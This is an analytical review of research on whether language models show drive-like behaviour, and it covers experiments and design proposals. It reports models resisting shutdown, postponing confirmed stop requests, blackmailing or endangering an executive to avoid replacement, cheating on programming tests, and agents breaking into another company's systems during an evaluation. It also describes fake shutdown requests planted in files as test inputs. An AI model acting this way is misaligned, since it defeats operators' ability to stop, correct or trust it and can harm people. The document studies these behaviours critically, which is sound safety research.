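The key-collecting agent clearly meets the last two tests, because it gives up reward to gather keys it no longer needs. But keys exist only in its maze, whereas hunger affects an animal almost everywhere. The CoinRun agent is a weaker example, because nothing suggests that it ran right despite an interest in the coin.

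Yudelson and Ivanov's models cheated even when the prompt emphatically told them not to, so the habit could override an instruction. But they behaved normally when there was no reward they could see or guess, which suggests that their cheating was a way of getting a score.

The hostile behaviour comes closest to passing all three tests. A model that has learned to write insecure code gains nothing by recommending the enslavement of humanity in a conversation about something else, so its answer cannot be a step towards passing a programming test. The trading assistant is harder to interpret, because framing a colleague would increase its influence and it may have worked this out on the spot. The hostile behaviour also mixes many things, including bad advice, deceit and hostility, without consistently aiming at any one of them. It looks more like a change of character than a single drive such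 as hunger. To find out whether it competes with other aims, researchers would need a test in which behaving badly gains the model nothing and requires it to give up something it otherwise pursues.

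## Do today's language models behave as if they had drives?

Companies train language models on text written by people who fear death, then on long tasks that an interruption would spoil. Either kind of training could give a model something like a survival drive. Researchers have looked for one by threatening models with shutdown, placing them in simulated worlds where they can die, asking them what they prefer, and examining their internal activity.

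Some models resist shutdown, but a survival drive is rarely the only possible explanation. The model may be unable to determine which of two instructions takes priority, or it may simply be trying to finish its task. It may also be playing a role learned from fiction or responding to signs that it is being tested. The most useful experiments change one of these factors and keep the threat of shutdown the same.

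### Shutting a model down in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published the best-known shutdown experiments in 2025. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the model received a message that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

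*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the results. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when told to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when the researchers told it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

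*Existential Indifference* (2026) cites a higher figure from Palisade, 97 percent, for a model explicitly told not to interfere. This figure presumably comes from another version of the prompt, since Palisade also tried putting the instruction in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Palisade ran the test on a robot in December 2025 and again saw some resistance.

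Thorstad thinks these results support only a modest conclusion, because nothing harmful depended on the maths problems, a single study of one task is a poor basis for a general claim, and most of the resistance that continued despite clear instructions came from one model. These are fair points about catastrophe, which is his subject. They matter less for the question of what models do by default, because o3 and GPT-5 also resisted shutdown at least 88 percent of the time when they weren't told to allow it, and ordinary users seldom think to give that instruction.

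### Does the resistance survive clearer instructions?

Palisade's test gave the models two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 re-analysis from Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested whether this conflict explained the models' resistance to shutdown. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted the model as complying only if it ran the command immediately after the shutdown message.

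| Version of the test | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown message may appear and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions, and the model should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one after someone wipes it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has finished its task | 100% |

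The 93 percent in the first row is Gemini's overall failure rate, not its rate of sabotage, because any other action also counted as a failure, including an attempt to submit its answers early. In the third row, the instructions also explained how to comply, because the model had sometimes stopped running commands altogether, believing that this was how to accept a shutdown.

The last two rows are the most informative. If Gemini had a survival drive, telling it that someone would wipe and replace it should have increased its resistance, but it complied every time. It also complied every time when asked to shut down after the task, when it no longer needed to stay on to finish. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate in those versions is probably below 0.3 percent. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 trials each, both with the clarified instructions and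 when the shutdown came after the task.

The re-analysis covered three models but not Grok 4, the clearest exception to its explanation. Google DeepMind found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than its own, so small differences in wording matter. The two researchers conclude that the test is too sensitive to wording to measure a mild preference for survival, and their results don't rule one out.

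They also looked for signs that Gemini suspected a test. When it failed to comply, Gemini questioned in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33 percent of episodes without an advance warning and 89 percent of episodes with one. The warning reduced failures with this suspicion from about 310 to about 140, and failures without it from about 620 to about 20. In almost all the failures that remained after a warning, Gemini had considered that it might be solving a puzzle. But if a model doubts that the threat is real, its compliance is also weak evidence of what it would do in a real shutdown.

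In the discussion below the post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected to the word "ambiguity". He thought the model had recognised that avoiding shutdown would help with its goal, but gave more weight to explicit instructions. He expected the problem to return because developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful means to an end. Nanda replied that a narrow motive was enough to explain the results: the model avoids this shutdown because it would stop this task. He said they did not show that training had made models seek to preserve themselves in general.

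This disagreement is mostly about the future. Both men describe an instrumental goal, and researchers at Palisade also attribute much of the resistance to something like a drive to complete tasks rather than a wish to survive.

### Shutdown requests to 2026 models

In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues tested seven newer models on a wider range of work. They took recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks, cut each one off partway through, inserted a request to stop, and asked the model what to do next. They used 50 tasks from each of two standard collections, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions from SWE-chat, which records real developers working with AI agents. Testing every model with six different requests at ten points in each task took 63,000 trials.

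The instructions named a trusted operator, and the model could ask for a check of the shutdown request's digital signature before deciding whether to stop. Models failed to stop in 0.8 percent of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the trusted operator and the signature check, and the request arrived as ordinary text. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the agent read during its work, and in these cases the agent should keep working.

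| Model (Terminal-Bench tasks) | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

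Fable 5's rate of resisting stop requests fell from 23 percent to zero once it could check who was asking, and it stopped for only one fake request, as an agent that distrusts unsigned messages would. Without the fake requests, the 23 percent might have looked like an attachment to staying on. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always stopped for genuine requests, but it also stopped for most of the fakes, so it obeyed partly because it was gullible. The signature check came with extra instructions about who could stop the agent, which may have helped as much as the check itself. The researchers found that few of the Terminal-Bench responses that called a request suspicious had used the check.

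How often agents failed to stop depended heavily on the wording of the request. Without the signature check, 20.6 percent of responses on SWE-bench and 31.1 percent on Terminal-Bench failed to stop after a message that the agent had used 95 percent of its token budget, the amount of text it may process. When the message said that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt, only 0.9 and 3.1 percent failed to stop. Both messages told the agent to terminate immediately, so the threat to the agent was the same. A tendency to finish the job would explain a difference that large, but a survival drive would not. Kimi K3 responded to the budget message with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

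With the signature check in place, the failure rate in all three settings was lowest after a message that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes. This message gave the agent no reason to keep working, but it also removed most of the threat because it did not mention terminating the agent. That makes it harder to tell which change lowered the failure rate.

Some models kept working even after the check confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine. These cases made up 60.8 percent of the failures to stop on SWE-chat. As a share of all trials, they made up about 0.9 percent on SWE-chat, 0.4 percent on Terminal-Bench and 0.2 percent on SWE-bench. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed the request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished its fix but not yet submitted it.

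Biyani and colleagues used another model to label the reasons that models gave for not stopping. On Terminal-Bench, the models called the request suspicious in 38.6 percent of these responses and put the task first in 22 percent. On SWE-bench, they gave no reason in about half. None of the main categories concerns the model's own survival, although between 8 and 17 percent of responses fell into a mixed category for everything else. The researchers acknowledge that a stated reason may differ from the actual cause, but the stated reasons are at least consistent with the effect of the wording.

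The seven models might also have behaved well because they recognised a test. Two outside models rated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Transcripts from the two benchmarks scored about 0.95 and 0.98 with the shutdown exchange included, while those from SWE-chat averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 given to transcripts from real use. The failure rate on SWE-chat was between the rates on the two benchmarks, so the less recognisable tests did not reveal much hidden resistance. However, the three settings used different software and scoring rules, and the judges' ratings may not reflect whether the tested models recognised a test.

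### Blackmail, and a part learned from fiction

An agent that works for a few more steps after a request to stop usually does little harm. *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models would do something plainly wrong when they faced replacement. In the main scenario, the model played Alex, an email assistant at an invented company. It learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair.

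In an Anthropic test, models from every major developer sometimes threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless the executive cancelled plans to replace them. Anthropic reported a rate of up to 96 percent for its own Claude Opus 4, and Fortune (2025) reported 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1, the lowest of the five rates it highlighted. In a more extreme version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", the executive also opposed the model's goal, and most models took actions that led to the executive's death.

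These rates are hard to compare with the shutdown experiments, because the researchers built the scenario so that a harmful act was the obvious way to avoid replacement. The results show that some models would threaten a person in that situation. To find out why, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the behaviour of Claude 4 models:

- Anthropic's training in good behaviour had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
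- Training for other abilities had produced it as a side effect.
- The safety training had covered mostly conversations, so in an unfamiliar situation with emails and tools the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text.

They now think the third explanation accounts for most of it. On this view, the model treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it with the kind of AI found in science fiction.

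In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. This is some evidence that the misbehavior came from the character the model was playing rather than from a survival drive, which should not depend on a name. The model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so its safety-trained character did not fully prevent it.

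Changing the training data also changed the model's behaviour. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories in which AI systems behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail or shutdown. This makes it plausible that the model originally learned much of the behaviour from fiction, but it is not proof, because training can reduce a behaviour without reversing its original cause. The documents about principles may also account for some of the drop.

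Training the model on examples of an AI turning down similar temptations helped surprisingly little, reducing the average rate over three scenarios from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people facing their own dilemmas, worked equally well.

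Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, this is weak evidence of better character, because Anthropic trained both on similar scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more than later models in situations unlike its training. The later models' results are more reassuring because Anthropic did not train them on such scenarios, but their training text could still have included the published scenario.

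*Narration-of-Thought*, a June 2026 study of ways to prompt models for ethical reasoning, reran two of the original scenarios. Models from several developers refused, or seemed to be refusing when their answers reached the length limit. The study concludes that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios. Many newer models no longer resort to blackmail in the published scenario, but researchers don't know how much of this is due to a change in disposition.

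### Worlds in which agents can die

Laboratory animals show their drives most clearly when they lack food. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a similar position, in a simulated world of 30 by 30 squares. Each agent was a language model whose energy fell with every step, and it died when the energy ran out. It could collect more energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent to take its energy. The instructions described these rules but set no goal.

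When energy was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared. In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other source of energy. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 percent. The other five models, including both of Anthropic's, never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 percent of trials.

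Every attack rate in this test is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. GPT-4o's 83.3 percent would then be five attacks in six trials. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's rate fell to 16.7 percent, or one attack in six. If the sentence had no effect, a difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. The same sentence reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 50 percent to 0 and did not change Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

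Masumori and Ikegami interpret the fall in GPT-4o's rate as a sign that its aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct, because it faded when the danger was only a game. The result fits at least as well with a model that continues a story plausibly, writing a desperate character when the text describes a struggle for life and a more relaxed one when it describes a game. The agents also had strong cues about the kind of story. They were told that they would die without energy and that they could attack and kill, and they were asked every turn to describe their "thoughts and feelings".

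Another test put survival in conflict with a task. The researchers told agents to fetch treasure to the north within 20 steps, and in one version the path crossed poison that would soon kill them. Four models, including GPT-4o, followed the instruction in a third of trials with the poison. When the path was safe, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku had followed it every time, and GPT-4o-mini had followed it half the time.

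GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went ahead despite the poison, but they advanced about 7 steps on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path. The poison seems to have stopped them halfway, so an agent that refused to enter may have done so because it expected to die before delivering the treasure, not because it valued its survival more. To separate these explanations, the experiment would need a version in which the agent died only after completing the task.

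### What models say they prefer

A simpler method is to ask models about their preferences, as Ethan Perez and colleagues did with questionnaires in 2023. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), they found that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and models with more training on human ratings expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. The 2026 study made a very small model choose between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper notes that choosing KEEP does not demonstrate any motive to survive.

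A single answer can be accidental, so in *Utility Engineering* (2025) Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for a pattern across many answers. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in text, and fitted a scale that gives each outcome a value. The larger the difference in value between two outcomes, the more predictable the choice should be. Such a scale would fit poorly if a model chose at random, or if it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The scale fitted better for larger models, and in some cases it gave AI systems a higher value than people.

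The method forces a model to choose even when it is indifferent, so a slight bias can look like a value. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences models express are highly unstable when the format of the question changes. Both findings can be true, because a model may answer consistently within one format and give a different set of consistent answers in another. But hunger doesn't reverse when someone rewords a question about food, so preferences that change with the format would fail the test of persistence.

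In 2026, Matteo Migliarini and colleagues devised a test that avoids some of these problems by comparing a model with itself. As *Existential Indifference* describes it, a model must decide whether new software should replace old software. In one version the model is the system already in use, and in the other it is the proposed replacement. If it invents costs of switching when it would be replaced, but dismisses equivalent costs when it would be the replacement, its judgement depends on its own position.

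Keeping the facts the same while changing the model's interest is a clever design, but it can't distinguish self-interest from role-playing, since a model that has learned how people defend their own jobs would show the same bias. Yujin Potter and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes act to preserve another model, so protective behaviour toward AI systems need not come from self-interest.

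### Emotion-like patterns inside a model

In animals, the evidence for drives comes from activating the cells responsible as well as from observing behaviour. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as happiness, desperation or brooding, about characters who felt that emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity.

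For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activity across the stories for that emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result was an *emotion vector*, a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to that emotion. The vectors responded to meaning more than to particular words. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose towards a dangerous level, although only the number in the sentence had changed.

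The researchers then tested whether the vectors were related to the model's preferences. They asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders. The activities ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

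To test whether the vectors influenced the model's choices, the researchers added each of 35 vectors to its internal activity while it read half of the activities, a method called *steering*. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average. If the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, this increase would lead it to choose the steered one about 77 percent of the time. Steering with "hostile" lowered scores by 303 points, which would reduce an even chance to about 15 percent.

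Steering also affected serious misbehaviour. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22 percent of the time in scenarios like the one with the executive's affair. The rate rose when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector and fell when they strengthened "calm". According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which summarises the work, moderate strengthening of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but under stronger steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. In programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly, the "desperate" vector became more active after each failure and less active once a cheat passed the tests. Steering with this vector increased cheating.

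That pattern resembles hunger more closely than anything in the shutdown experiments. It builds up while a need goes unmet, pushes the model towards whatever ends the problem, and fades when the problem ends. Steering shows that the internal state helps cause the behaviour, as activating AgRP neurons with light does in mice.

However, the comparison fails on duration. AgRP neurons can stay active for hours while a mouse goes without food, because its body still lacks energy, though they go quiet as soon as it detects food. The emotion vectors reflect whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, and when Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of an emotional state that persists in the model's activity. The model can still look back at earlier parts of a conversation, so an emotion could affect it throughout that conversation.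 But no bodily need sustains the emotion, and a new conversation starts without it.

The researchers do not conclude that the model feels anything or that its emotions work like human ones. They also do not claim that emotions have a special status inside it, because the same method could find vectors for physical soreness or hunger. A model that has read about hunger may represent it well without lacking anything itself. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, considers it debatable whether such findings can teach us anything about how biological brains compute emotion.

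### Survival or the task?

Researchers have also deliberately trained models to have a survival disposition, which gives some idea of what one would look like. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on sample answers that treat their continued operation as worth preserving. Another model then talked with them in 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events, and a judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. In one conversation that scored 8, the trained model argued clearly for its continued existence, citing losses such as unfinished work and accumulated knowledge of the user, but it did not refuse or deceive.

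The deliberately trained model argued for its own survival across many situations, but Biyani and colleagues saw almost the reverse in released models. Without the signature check, in 77 percent of the responses that failed to stop, the agent kept working without refusing or asking for a delay.

The released models' resistance to shutdown fails two of the tests for a drive-like disposition. It varies across tasks, since Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop 0.9 percent of the time on one set of programming tasks and 11.7 percent on another. It also disappeared in Google DeepMind's experiment when staying on no longer helped with the task. It does compete with other aims, because some models kept running despite a request to stop that they had confirmed was genuine, but explicit instructions usually overrode it.

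A tendency to complete the task fits the evidence better. It appeared in maths problems, programming benchmarks and real developers' sessions, and it sometimes led models to continue despite a legitimate order to stop. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its August investigation that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

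It is less clear whether this tendency continues when it serves no purpose. Models rarely kept working after a message that the team had cancelled the task, which suggests that they were following an instruction rather than satisfying an appetite. But in those trials the team also told the agent, in the same message, that its changes were useless. Nobody has reported an experiment that lets an agent discover for itself that its work has become pointless, as the maze agent could have with its useless keys.

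The tests also gave every model its goal in its instructions, so they could not detect a goal acquired in training, which might affect behavior only when no instruction applied. Biyani and colleagues point out that the tests would also score an agent as perfectly compliant if it persuaded its operator never to send a shutdown request.

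## Should drives be built into AI on purpose?

The shutdown experiments suggest that training can make a model keep working after someone has told it to stop, although nobody designed it to do so. Some researchers conclude that designers should choose an AI's motives instead of leaving them to training. Others would rather build systems without goals.

LeCun and Zador argued in 2019 that AI would have no drives of its own. LeCun has since proposed building some in, and *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) sketches an agent with hard-wired counterparts of hunger, pain, fear, curiosity and empathy.

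### LeCun's fixed cost

The motives in LeCun's design come from a *cost module*, which gives every state of the world a number for the agent's discomfort in it. The agent acts to keep this number low over time. The number has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Here s is a state of the world. IC is the *intrinsic cost*, which designers write and learning cannot change. TC is the *trainable cost*, or *critic*, which learns to predict the intrinsic cost that will follow a state. The intrinsic cost acts as a reward function with the sign reversed, and the critic resembles the learned values in the dopamine formula.

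For a robot, the intrinsic cost might rise with a low battery, excessive force or dangerous heat. It might fall when the robot experiences something new, receives praise or sees people happy. LeCun compares the intrinsic cost module to the amygdala.

The agent plans in a loop:

1. A module called the actor proposes a sequence of actions.
2. A learned model of the world predicts the states that would follow.
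3. The cost module adds up the costs of those states.
4. The actor revises the sequence to lower the total, carries out the first action, and starts again.

The critic predicts later intrinsic cost, so the agent does not have to simulate everything. A robot that once ran out of power after climbing the stairs can learn to expect a high cost from stairs when its battery is low. The agent trains the critic by recalling a past state and the intrinsic cost that came later, then moving the critic's prediction towards that cost. The agent can also train a separate network to copy its best plans, which lets it act without planning. That network does not use the cost module, so it would keep doing what the drives favoured when it was trained, like a habit.

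The intrinsic cost is itself a weighted sum of separate terms, one for each drive. Suppose a robot with a low battery hears someone crying, and one term measures distress by the sound:

| Plan | Battery cost | Distress cost | Total, equal weights | Total, distress counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and help | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Go and recharge | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Close the door, then recharge | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

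Doubling the weight on distress makes the robot choose helping over recharging. But the third plan, closing the door, still has the lowest intrinsic cost because the door muffles the crying. The critic cannot correct this mistake because it learns only from the intrinsic cost, so it would learn to rate closed doors as good.

LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost must be immune to learning and to outside modification, because otherwise the agent's behaviour might drift or collapse. Taken literally, this would also prevent engineers from repairing it, which is hard to reconcile with his 2019 argument that they could correct a machine by changing its objectives. He may mean only that nothing the agent encounters should alter its drives, and that engineers could still replace them. But an agent that plans ahead to minimise its current intrinsic cost has a reason to avoid having it replaced.

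Another module, the configurator, adjusts the weights on the drives to suit the task, and LeCun calls it the most mysterious part of his proposal. An agent could therefore have an unchangeable empathy term whose weight the configurator had reduced to almost nothing.

Some intrinsic costs are also much easier to specify than others. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded constraints among them. A battery gauge or a speed limit is simple to wire in, but a person's suffering is not, because the agent learns its own concepts. This is the difficulty that Turner described with trees.

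### How would one write concern for people?

Byrnes thinks an AI that learns the way a brain does will need a designed reward function to play the role of the hypothalamus and brainstem. He therefore sees LeCun's intrinsic cost as the right place to look for a solution, but he objects that nobody knows what to put in it.

He argues that several drives on LeCun's list would work against human control. An AI that is penalised for low battery charge, and realises that people may decide not to recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply. An AI that avoids pain or seeks novelty has similar reasons to prevent people from hurting or boring it. Leaving these drives out would not be enough, because curiosity may be necessary for learning and because an AI that simply wanted to design a better solar cell would still benefit from having resources and staying on. Treating the AI well would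 not be enough either. Sociopaths feel hunger, pain and curiosity, but treating them kindly does not reliably make them kind in return.

LeCun's paper has only a few phrases about empathy, so Byrnes had to guess how it might work. In his version, people watch video from the robot's camera and score each moment from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A network learns to predict the scores, and engineers then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost module.

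Byrnes imagines an AI with this drive that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin. They are close by, feel no pain, and thank the AI continually, so every score is perfect. He guesses that some failure of this general kind would be pretty likely and sees no strong reason to expect the design to prevent it. The frozen scorer and the critic would both have to score situations unlike any they had learned from. A planner makes their errors more dangerous because its search for the plan with the lowest predicted cost will find plans that they wrongly rate as excellent.

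Human concern usually follows what a person believes, and not just what they see. A mother who learns that her smiling child is seriously ill does not feel reassured by the smile. In Byrnes's account of social instincts, learned circuits make this possible by responding to what people seem to feel, even people who are absent. A designed social drive would have to do several things that the scoring network does not:

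- It would have to become attached to the AI's concept of how people are really doing, and stay attached as that concept improved.
- It would have to make other people's suffering unpleasant to the AI, whereas people sometimes enjoy a rival's.
- It would have to outweigh the AI's other drives even when nobody could stop it from ignoring people.

Ordinary people have selfish drives as well as kind ones, and they sometimes act on the selfish ones. Copying human social instincts perfectly would therefore give an AI a human level of decency, which might not be enough in a system with far more power than any person.

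Byrnes's argument is strongest for an agent that learns its values mainly from a reward. Language models learn most of what they know by predicting text, which already contains much about kindness. Anthropic reduced blackmail in its tests by training a model on examples that explained the ethical reasons for refusing, without having to write a formula for human welfare. This approach may not remain enough for agents trained for longer on the results of their actions, since training that accidentally rewarded cheating sometimes made models behave worse in other ways.

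### Hinton's maternal instincts

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on AI, made the best-known proposal for a built-in social drive. In his keynote at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he called for AI systems that care deeply about people (Shibu, 2025, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’*). He expects AI to become much more intelligent than humans and, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, thinks that trying to keep such machines permanently subservient will not work.

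According to Fortune (2025), Hinton thinks a superintelligent AI will have a strong desire to survive and to gain more control. The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, so he suggested that AIs should be the mothers and people the babies. He also addressed the worry that a superintelligent AI might delete its maternal instinct, saying that most of these AI mothers would choose to keep it "because they don't want us to die" (SaskToday).

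The SaskToday column described this as stranger than Hinton's usual warnings about extinction. Strangeness is a weak objection, since LeCun had already proposed built-in empathy in drier language. A stronger objection is that none of these reports describes a mechanism. Hinton names the result Byrnes wants, but the problem Byrnes faces is how to produce it.

The comparison with mothers also supports less than Hinton claims. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but it does not decide where the family lives or when it goes to the doctor. Its mother constantly overrules it, even though she cares about it. Adults who want to run their own lives might not accept that arrangement with an AI, even if its care for them were entirely sincere.

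Hinton's argument that the instinct would last is more convincing, because it rests on Bostrom's point that agents have reason to protect their goals. But for the same reason, an AI with a slightly wrong idea of what was good for its "babies" would resist having it corrected. Hinton also says only that "most of them" would keep the instinct, so some AIs might drop it, and people would have to rely on the others to restrain those that did.

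In the hamster experiments, losing the midline cortex as well as the neocortex made the animals poor mothers. Good maternal care therefore apparently depends partly on structures outside the hypothalamus and brainstem, which suggests that engineers could not copy it as a single part.

### Would many opposed drives be safer?

If one drive can go wrong, a designer might install many and let them restrain each other. Chen and Macosko make a case for this in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*. They point out that companies usually train a large language model first and only then adjust it with a reward inferred from human preferences, whereas evolution gave animals an elaborate system of opposing drives. They suggest that alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people want, may be hard because engineers are trying to align powerful learners without a system as detailed.

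An agent with many needs that it can satisfy has less reason to pursue any one of them without limit. A mouse that is hungry, thirsty and frightened cannot devote itself entirely to eating, and in Keramati and Gutkin's model, food stops being rewarding once the body has enough.

But Chen and Macosko also give the best evidence against relying on it. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate has warmed, the plants' growing season has shifted, but the caribou still migrate at the same time of year. The human appetite for sugar goes wrong in a similar way, even though people also have neurons that restrain eating, because these opposing drives were balanced for the foods that existed when they evolved.

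Chen and Macosko compare this with an AI that learned it could score more in a boat-racing game by spinning in a circle and collecting power-ups than by finishing the race. A second reward for finishing might have prevented this, but the AI's designers would have had to foresee the problem or notice it afterwards, and noticing it is easy in a video game.

The difficulty is greater for a capable AI, because it could change its surroundings much faster than people changed theirs. For each of its drives, it might find an equivalent of refined sugar, something that satisfies the drive without serving its purpose. Engineers can revise a reward function in an afternoon, whereas evolution needs many generations to change a drive. This is an advantage as long as the AI permits the revision.

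The proposal also assumes that evolution solved the problem that engineers face. But evolution selected drives that helped animals survive and reproduce, including the urge to attack rivals. Chen and Macosko report no experiment that compares agents with many opposed drives to agents with a few, so their explanation of why alignment is hard is a hypothesis. A useful test would train both kinds of agent in one environment, move them to another, and measure which did more harm by the designers' standards.

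### Bengio's system without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose that instead of an agent, we build a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and predicts events. They think dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals, and the ability to act on the world. Their system would be intelligent but have no goals and very little ability to act.

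Bengio and colleagues also want to avoid training a system to imitate human text, because it may pick up human goals such as self-preservation. Such a system also learns what people would say, which may not be true. The Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody made a claim, and separately estimate whether the claim was correct.

It would have two parts. A *world model* produces theories that might explain the data and gives each a probability. An *inference machine* then uses the theories to calculate how likely an answer is. Suppose one theory, with a probability of 0.7, implies that a new pesticide has a 0.9 chance of killing bees, and a rival theory, with a probability of 0.3, implies a chance of 0.2. The answer is

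0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

The system cannot report 0.5 to please the manufacturer, because only one answer is correct given its theories. A real network would only approximate that answer, but Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power. If so, this system would become safer as it grew, whereas they expect agents to become more dangerous.

A prediction can still affect what it predicts, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the system what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence. This removes any incentive to steer events, but the forecasts may be wrong once people have read them.

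Bengio, Ghosn and colleagues (2026) later argued formally, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, that a predictor trained in this way can honestly predict agents without being one. They want to rule out "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified. They think that training which optimises for later outcomes in the world risks producing such behaviour, so their procedure does not optimise for those outcomes.

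In a conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that predictors with their own goals are an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so one is unlikely to arise by accident. This conclusion holds only if training does not favour such predictors. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about shutdown has the same weakness, because it assumes that training picks at random among the goals consistent with it.

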